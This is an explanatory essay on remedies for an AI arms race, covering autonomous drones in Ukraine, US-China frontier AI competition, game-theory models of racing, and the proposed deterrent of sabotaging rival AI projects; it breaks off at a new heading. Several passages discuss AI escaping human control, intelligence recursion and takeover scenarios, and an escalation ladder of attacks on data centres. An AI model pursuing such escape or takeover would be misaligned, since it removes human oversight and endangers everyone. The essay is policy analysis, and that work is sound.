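# Remedies for an AI arms race: bans, winning, inspection, joint projects and world authority, and how each has worked before

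## What is being raced for and what a remedy has to change

An AI arms race is a competition between states to gain military advantage through artificial intelligence, either by putting it into weapons or by being first to build the most capable general systems. Analysts have written about such a race since the mid-2010s. The United States and China are the main competitors, though Russia and Ukraine have made the fastest changes on the battlefield. Proposals for ending or limiting the race range from winning it to handing the technology to a world authority.

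The phrase "AI arms race" covers two contests, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) distinguished between them. In one, militaries compete to build autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In the other, states and companies compete to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system not confined to one kind of task. The second contest is now among the makers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its imagined endpoint has moved from AGI to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

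### The two contests in December 2026

In Ukraine both armies routinely use drones with "last-mile autonomy", which means that an operator picks the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia with no radio link back, and software on one of them, rather than an operator, chose what to hit. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Such drones are probably still a small share of the millions that the two sides have deployed, though reliable counts do not exist, according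 to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

The United States is preparing to buy on a similar scale. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Part of the increase comes from grouping all the department's unmanned programmes under one heading. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought a separate $50 billion or so in October and spoke of attack drones "into the millions in years to come". Both sums are requests, not appropriations.

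Talks on limits go more slowly. States negotiate over autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November they gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an accord, without deciding whether it would be binding. Activists in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* blamed Russia and the United States for this outcome.

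American frontier AI models lead and Chinese ones follow closely. A scholar in Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile". Donald Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) judges that neither government trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi Jinping has been asking for open cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

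Trump and Xi have also made agreements about AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the November agreement, said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

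### The security dilemma

The oldest explanation for why two governments keep racing when both see the danger is the security dilemma. No authority above states protects them, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the arms are only for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a war. The problem is worse when preparations for defence look just like preparations for attack.

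AI fits that last condition rather well. The historian Niall Ferguson gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). The American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. It gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model under a programme it presented as a precaution, but the same ability can be used to find flaws to exploit. Ferguson reckons that for at least six months the United States had such a model and China did not, and he calls Beijing's fear rational. He adds that press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in the American campaign against Iran, but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

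Chinese and American officials each fear the other country's models. The Associated Press reported in September that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named American models as tools for turning software flaws into weapons. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. Each official described his own side's build-up, or the need for one, as protection.

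Ferguson also suggests that China might move to control Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, before the American lead becomes decisive. This is speculation about Xi's reasoning, and Ferguson offers no direct evidence for it, but a state that expects to be weaker later does have a reason to act sooner.

### Two games with different cures

Fear and greed are both reasons to race, and they call for different remedies. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows the difference. In the example below, two states, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's result first.

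| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so in this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

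Promises do not help here, because if A believes B's promise, A's best move is to race and collect the 4. Somebody has to change the payoffs by enforcing restraint. Racing always yields exactly 1 more than restraint, so a penalty works if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 1. The penalty must be greater than 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and greater than 10 if they catch one in ten. Poor inspection therefore requires severe penalties, and few of those are available against a great power.

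Between great powers, the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. If the game repeats, a side that cheats gains 1 in every round before the rival notices (4 instead of 3), then loses 2 in every round afterwards (1 instead of 3). If each round counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before it, cheating leaves that side no better off overall as long as the rival notices and responds within ten rounds. If governments are less patient and each round counts for only seven-tenths as much, the rival has three rounds. This calculation no longer applies if a few rounds of cheating can win the contest for good, as some people expect with superintelligence, because there are then no later rounds in which the cheating side loses.

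A lone racer's payoff could instead be 2 rather than 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because a state that rushes to build a superintelligence may lose control of it.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain as well, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together if none of them runs off after a hare. Neither side gains by racing while the other restrains, so the agreement needs no penalty for cheating, but it can still fail if either side doubts that the other will restrain.

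Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If falling behind is worth −3 instead of 0, the threshold rises to four-fifths. Even when the two sides need only assurance, they can need a lot of it. Inspectors may therefore be as useful here as in the first game, though their job is to reassure honest parties rather than to catch cheats.

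The game that states are in depends on what their leaders believe about winning alone. A leader who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" has the payoffs of the first table, while one who takes the loss of control seriously has those of the second. One leader of the first kind is enough to cause a race. If A has the payoffs of the first table and B those of the second, A races whatever B does, and B, knowing this, races too. Persuading a rival that winning is dangerous may then do more to prevent a race than any treaty clause.

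Autonomous weapons look closer to the first table for everyone, because a drone that jamming cannot stop is worth having whether or not the enemy has one. Most of the harm from its mistakes also falls on people other than its users.

### The objection to the phrase "arms race"

Many scholars think "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition beyond weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Companies also build much of it, and they have customers to please. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, argue that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. They compare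 the alarm in Washington over a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

The United States and China may also be racing toward different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that industry constraints and Beijing's own policy have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". This matters more than the dispute over wording, because if China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, both tables misstate its choices, and an American rush to get there first could create the competitor that Washington fears.

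A race requires only a belief that coming second will be very damaging, and people can hold that belief about a commercial product as well as a weapon. Hatz notes that scholars who avoid the term "arms race" often write "technology race" instead, but the change of name does not make the competition any milder. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, combines the security dilemma with the features of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the prize is and the first to arrive gains most. In that model, spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

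American export controls also support the reply. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds, a step governments don't usually take to hold back a rival's office software.

So the racing can be real even if "arms race" is a poor label for it. But the objection to the label raises problems that any remedy must deal with. A limit on general-purpose AI might take something from hospitals and banks, which a limit on warheads does not. Private firms that never signed anything would also have to obey the AI limit.

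### The remedies and where the lists came from

Most lists of remedies come from people who worried about AI escaping human control. They saw that one careful team could make one safe system, but that this would not stop a careless team elsewhere. The researcher Daniel Dewey proposed four solutions: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own across the globe, a project that AI has made powerful enough to stop the others, or some other decisive technological advantage. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports Dewey's list and replaces it with one based on how many advanced AIs end up existing.

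Turchin and colleagues call their first group "No AI", in which a ban or some other obstacle prevents the technology. They had little hope for a ban, which they thought only a powerful world government could make work. The second group is "One AI", in which the first superintelligent system stops any others from appearing. In the third, many AIs police one another. In the fourth, humans merge with AI or become part of it.

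This scheme is awkward for somebody choosing a policy because it groups outcomes that are very different for the rival state. It counts the AIs at the end, so "One AI" covers both a superpower that seizes a decisive advantage and an "AI CERN", a shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had proposed a shorter list of remedies a year before: a worldwide project under the United Nations, modelled on the International Space Station; a watchdog agency that could freeze unlawful programmes; and perhaps a "Nanny AI" to delay everyone else. They wanted these in layers, so that if one failed the others would still work. They also thought it easier to get people to build something together than to set up a body that forbids things. Even so, they concluded that an AI arms race "most likely cannot be stopped, only managed".

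The most recent of these lists comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four trajectories:

- Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and at some point use them.
- US National Project: the American government races for advanced AI and then for control over everyone else's.
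- Light-Touch: private companies carry on much as now.
- Threat of Sabotage: states keep AI slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrent that other writers have proposed.

Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory for four dangers. The Halt gets "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, and "mid" for a bad lock-in, such as a lasting global tyranny. The National Project gets "high" for everything except misuse. Light-Touch gets "high" for loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage gets "high" for war. The ratings are the judgements of two people whose institute favours a halt, and are for trajectories already under way. The difficulty with a halt is achieving it, which Barnett and Scher list in a separate column of drawbacks as "difficult to implement".

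These lists offer little on ordinary autonomous weapons, and none sorts its entries by what a rival would have to accept. Sorting them that way is more useful to a government, because it cannot force a rival to agree.

| Remedy | What a rival must accept | Nearest entry in the earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the race | Nothing | US National Project (Barnett and Scher) |
| Deterring a rival's bid for dominance | No agreement, but its projects must stay visible and open to attack | Threat of Sabotage (Barnett and Scher) |
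| Banning a kind of weapon | The loss of one weapon among many | None |
| Halting or capping frontier AI | A stop or limit on its own most advanced work | "No AI" (Turchin and colleagues) |
| An inspection agency | Outsiders inside its facilities | A UN agency like the one for nuclear energy (Turchin and colleagues) |
| A joint project | Shared talent, money and secrets | "AI CERN" (Turchin and colleagues) |
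| A single world authority | The loss of its right to build alone | A UN project for the "first and only AGI" (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy) |

The order is rough, because a joint project among allies needs nothing from a rival and a cap will usually need inspectors. Light-Touch is missing because it leaves the race as it is. Two of the groups from 2019, the AI police force and the merging of humans with machines, are missing because they concern what a future world would be like more than anything states could agree on now.

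### Four questions to ask of any remedy

The first is whether anyone can define the restricted thing. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how hard that is, even when there is wreckage to examine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The weapons specialist who wrote for Salon classed it as a less comprehensive form of autonomy, because humans had chosen the petrol station and the software only the final aim point. A treaty would have to settle which of them is right. With frontier AI, the difficulty is that the same system may be both useful and dangerous.

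The next factor is whether others can verify compliance. This determines the inspectors' catch rate in the first game and is the source of confidence in the second. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could infer that the drones were autonomous only after the attack, when they found no antenna for reaching an operator and, inside two of the drones, a small computer that sells from $249. Frontier AI is easier to monitor for now because training it takes many thousands of advanced chips, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

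Another question is whether the leading powers will join. In October, 163 states backed a call at the United Nations to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Despite that large majority, no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty followed in November. An agreement on frontier AI needs far fewer signatures, but two of them are the hardest to get.

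The last test is what happens when a party cheats or leaves. Arms controllers call a dash past an agreed limit a breakout, and the time the others have to act once it begins is the response window. The repeated game implies that this window has to be long enough for the others to notice and respond before the cheater's gains become permanent. A remedy can pass the other three tests and fail this one if leaving is legal and catching up takes years.

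The November understanding between Trump and Xi can be tested against all four. The leading powers have joined, and they are the only parties. The definition is weak because, in Bessent's account, the rule covers any "major military operation", and each side can decide for itself what is major. Compliance would be very hard to see, because satellites can't photograph a human giving approval inside a command centre. If one side secretly let the machines decide, the other might learn of it only from the speed of an attack.

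## Acting without an agreement: winning the race or deterring a rival

A government that cannot reach an agreement with its rival can try to win the race, or it can threaten to wreck any project that would let the rival win. The United States has openly chosen the first option. The second is mostly a proposal, although its best-known advocates think this kind of deterrence already exists between the United States and China.

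To win the race, a country has to get ahead, then stop its rival from stealing or copying what put it ahead, and then turn the lead into a lasting advantage. Politicians talk mostly about the first step, but the last matters most, because if the lead runs out, the two countries are level again, each with more dangerous systems than before.

### How the United States is trying to win

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, telling agencies to cut rules that slow developers down, speed up permits for data centres, and help companies sell whole packages of American chips and models to allies. Most of the money is private. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture, that January, but *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that spending has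 lagged well behind that figure.

Even so, the administration has restricted an American AI company at least once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as controlled exports, and the company withdrew them for nearly three weeks.

A country can also get ahead by slowing its rival, which is the purpose of the American export controls. They cover the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Chips are a good target because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the compute used to build a model largely determines what it can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks two bottlenecks hold China back: the controls on machinery make it costly to produce chips on the scale that frontier AI needs, and the software for Chinese chips is buggy and badly documented. Epoch therefore expects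 Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

Chinese developers can sometimes get restricted chips. Smugglers have supplied Nvidia chips through large networks, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Defenders of licensed sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. Critics say the sales give China computing power, the one thing it is short of. Epoch's account supports both arguments. But the race might be decided within a few years, and the chips would add to China's computing power immediately, while any benefit to the US from Chinese dependence would come later, if at all.

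Protecting the lead has proved harder. In 2026 the dispute was mainly over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Beijing company Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this with millions of exchanges. In July Bessent, the treasury secretary, promised an investigation. Reporters asked Trump whether China was stealing American intellectual property, and he replied, "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them", according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026). In September three US security agencies formally accused six Chinese companies.

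It is uncertain how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one American official considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is also hard to stop, because a company earns money by letting customers query its model, and every answer it sells could be used to train someone else's.

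Theft may be harder still to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) judge it implausible that American companies could keep their secrets from a rival superpower. If they are right, a lead lasts only about as long as a rival takes to steal those secrets and use them. Closing every route for spies could take years. It would also drive out foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. All three writers are familiar with how these firms work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

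### How long the lead is

Using model data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The CAISI evaluation also shows that V4 Pro's apparent lag depends heavily on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that were not public, so no developer could have trained on them. On one of those, which has a model rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public science test, the scores were 90% and 96%.

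Later estimates of the gap are smaller. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Axios declared the American lead gone after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding and cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship.

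That was premature, at least for the abilities that worry generals. The British and American testing centres gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, since American models refuse many hacking requests and so leave fewer answers to copy.

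Trump's estimate is much longer. "We're about maybe a year and a half up on China," he said in The Straits Times' *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*. That is longer than any gap Epoch has measured. He may know about unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out, but China has unreleased models too. On the published evidence, an American government that wants to turn its lead into a permanent advantage has well under a year to do it.

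### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States once led the nuclear arms race by four years, during which no other country had an atomic bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Officials had expected the Soviets to take longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, thought they might need up to twenty years. He was counting on secrecy and on his efforts to buy up the known supplies of good uranium ore, much as Washington now tries to control chips. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the work from Washington, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Yet in July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

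Soviet miners found ore at home, in East Germany and in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. By that estimate, perfect security would have extended the monopoly to five or six years, still far less than Groves expected. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the Soviets that a bomb could work, which was more useful to them than any other secret.

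Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's bomb programme before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually considered a pacifist, also talked of threatening the Soviet Union with war. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disavowed his statement.

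The United States rejected preventive war partly for military reasons. It had nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. Truman's advisers made this argument in NSC-68, their strategy paper of April 1950, and added that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. Short of war, the nuclear monopoly achieved surprisingly little. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Berlin blockade that began the same year, and Moscow refused an American offer to hand the technology to an international authority.

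The hydrogen bomb lead closed faster. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, but it was the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to carry. Nine months later the Soviets tested a much weaker bomb that used some fusion fuel and was small enough for a bomber to drop. They tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on whether the weaker bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb.

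People who think AI will be different have a serious reason, which is that an AI system, unlike a bomb, can help to design its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. If this made progress ten times faster, a country that started seven months before its rival would use that time to make progress that would have taken almost six years at the old pace. A small lead could become a decisive one, provided that the rival neither stole the system nor attacked it in those seven months. The country would also have to keep the system under control, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably fail to do so if it started a recursion at full speed.

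Even six years' worth of progress might not be enough. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every enemy warhead on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys and move weapons at random. Even a country with much better AI and a far bigger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's argument is about what a cautious leader would risk, and it seems right for the first years of a lead. It is weaker if a superintelligence invents weapons nobody has thought of, though no country can plan its strategy around such weapons.

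### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how a race affects safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which the model treats as luck, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Then, with probability 1 − *s*, the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone.

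A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1 the team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and that is then its chance of a good outcome. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so overtaking is more attractive whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

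Leads are measured on the same scale as safety rather than in months, so a lead of 1 is big enough to make up for taking every precaution while the other team takes none. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be perfectly safe.

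This is partly good news for anyone who wants to win, because a long lead gives the leader time to be careful. But a short lead is worse than it looks. In the formula, halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, and American policymakers have put much more effort into the lead.

Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely in the model. If both teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is full, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds when the teams know everything about each other and one-half when neither knows even its own capability. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly which safety precautions to skip. This suggests that spying in an unrestrained race may make things worse. It is not an argument against inspectors, because the model has no agreements that information could support.

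Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in the same collection as Fearon. She thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is, and that a faster, more open race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies there that speed itself makes companies cut corners, and that they already do. The model has the same mechanism. Kreps's remedy depends on rivals being open while they race, and they have little reason to be.

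The model's results depend on its assumptions that there is one winner, that a disaster hits everyone equally, and that every team understands the risk. The last assumption is optimistic, because a leader who thinks AI risk is a "hoax", as Trump has called it, would choose less safety than the formula allows, however long the lead.

### The argument over a democratic coalition

The best-known case for keeping the lead comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI first, guard its supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off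 accepting the bargain.

Amodei's company sells the technology he wants the coalition to build, but his argument does not depend on his commercial interest. If AI can give one government lasting control over others, it matters a great deal which government gets it. He also wants more caution than the White House does, and by September 2026 he was warning Trump that going too fast could increase the risks.

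Dodge and Hochberg make a harsher case for out-competing China. They expect Beijing to sign any limit and ignore it, while American courts enforce it at home. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They argue that inspectors could not help, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They are right that a model's use is hard to inspect, but they also say that the way to hold a rival back is through its chip factories and electricity supply, which are relatively easy to observe.

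The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that wins the race to build it loses along with everyone else. He proposed instead that each superpower impose binding safety standards on its own companies, out of self-interest and without waiting for the other. The standards would allow useful tools and forbid uncontrollable systems. The two superpowers would then press the rest of the world to follow.

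This depends on Beijing sharing Tegmark's fear, and it may not. Fakti's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle* reports that Chinese experts mostly doubt that AI could become more powerful than a state that can cut off the AI's electricity and internet connection. They often see Western warnings as an attempt to slow China down.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies a different weakness in the case for racing. A state races because it thinks superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming power. If that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the state finishes, the system could cause a catastrophe if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it would have power over the state's own citizens. The belief that justifies racing therefore also implies that racing is very dangerous. The paper concludes that states face a problem of trust, like the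 stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue from national self-interest. They grant what racers usually assume, namely that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate the world), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. They also concede that faster progress would bring AI's benefits sooner and might help safety researchers, who need advanced systems to study.

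Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks outweigh the prize. They list five ways racing could lead to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something as bad. These include a takeover by AI that its makers cannot control, misuse by whoever does control it, and a preventive war. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had only a 5% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. The authors then withdraw some of their earlier concessions, doubting that AGI would allow complete domination and pointing out that a rival's decision to race depends partly on one's own actions.

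Critics of racing accept that it may make sense against a rival who is certain to race, so the disagreement is largely about whether China is racing. If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, as the Brookings article suggested, an American sprint does more harm than good. If China is already sprinting, the critics still have a point about the risks, but a government that stops alone may only leave its rival to take them.

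Amodei's coalition is easier to defend as a way to bargain from strength than as a way to win outright. Its last step is a deal with the adversary, so it only postpones the need for an agreement. It also has competition for supporters, since Xi has offered developing countries open-source AI and proposed a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran.

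### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals will not let any superpower win. A state that races for dominance could lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everybody. Its rivals would rather wreck the project than accept either outcome, and since each state knows this, none should try to win. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

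The threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on a rival's AI projects. If it finds a dangerous one, it can secretly sabotage the project, so that the training of a model goes wrong for no obvious reason. It can then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical strikes on the buildings. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that nobody would need to go beyond cyberattacks.

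They say this is already the default situation, since nobody can reliably defend a large data centre against missiles or a determined intelligence service. Keeping it stable takes work, however:

- Each side must be able to see what the other is building.
- Data centres must stay vulnerable. The model here is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.
- Each side must know in advance what the other would attack and how, so that it does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.
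- States must be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.
- Chips must not reach reckless governments or terrorists, whom threats may not deter.

MAIM requires laboratories to remain vulnerable to sabotage, which conflicts with trying to win the race. A country that hopes to win protects its laboratories as well as it can, and the better it protects them, the less its rival can rely on sabotage.

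One objection is that a state could hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that big data centres show up in satellite images and that AI companies are easy to spy on. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. This is a good answer about hiding buildings but a poor one about hiding the work inside them, because a data centre that serves millions of customers in the daytime can run secret research at night. To detect such research, they suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, though they call the idea speculative.

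Critics also complain that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but "a destabilising AI project" could describe much of what the leading companies already do. The obvious candidate is the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival would have to decide when assistance had become autonomy. Waiting for certainty may leave it too little time to stop a fast recursion, while acting early will sometimes mean attacking a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not guess. That may be so, but the deterrent would then depend on an agreement.

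The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Barnett and Scher rated that risk "high" for this path. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that what leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do, so a false alarm could lead to an attack. He adds that covert attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish them. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the danger by making the escalation ladder clear, preferring cyberattacks to missiles, and putting data centres far from cities. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, which could in principle carry messages about the escalation ladder.

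Some of the danger remains whatever rival states say to each other. MAD requires a state to carry out its threat only after it has been attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, in peacetime, at a nuclear-armed country's project that has not yet hurt anyone. Secrecy is also a problem, because covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for bad luck, but then it does not deter the victim.

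Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time and do not expect it to last for decades. During that time, they think, states that want AI's benefits would have a reason to accept verification. States have been sabotaging one another's nuclear programmes for more than forty years, and that history offers some evidence of how much time the standoff might gain.

### How much time attacks on nuclear programmes have bought

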